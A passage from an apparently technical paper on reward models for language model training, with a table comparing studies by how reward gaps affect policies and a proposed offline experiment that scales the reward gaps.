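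| Experiment | How the reward affects the policy | Could distorted gaps change the policy? | Measures of gap size tested on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-n | Selects a response | No | Pearson, calibration |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | Sets the size of online updates | Yes, during training | Pearson, calibration |
| Frick and colleagues | Selects pairs for offline DPO | No | None |
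| Razin and colleagues | Sets the size of online updates | Yes | Reward variance |
| Shang and colleagues | Sets the size of online updates | Yes | None |
| Rezk and colleagues | Competes with log-probabilities at each token | Yes | None |

None of these studies tests whether Pearson correlation within prompts, the regression slope or calibration predicts the quality of policies trained offline. The only offline experiment used a procedure that discards the gaps, and the only test of Pearson correlation and calibration used policies that were not trained offline. Hong and colleagues' comparison of DPO and EPA comes closest. The policies with more linear log-ratio rewards also had higher win rates, but the comparison included only a few policies, which differed in other ways too.

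A decisive experiment would keep the order of responses fixed and change only the reward gaps between them, as Razin and colleagues did for online training. It could start with a known reward, make doubled and squashed copies, and train a policy offline on each by regression on the reward gaps. Every copy would have 100% accuracy. If the theory is right, the policies would differ in true reward minus β times the KL divergence, adjusting β would correct for the doubling, and no single β would fully correct for the squashing. Adding copies with a few ranking errors would show whether accuracy or residual variance better predicts policy performance when a reward model has both ranking errors and distorted gaps.
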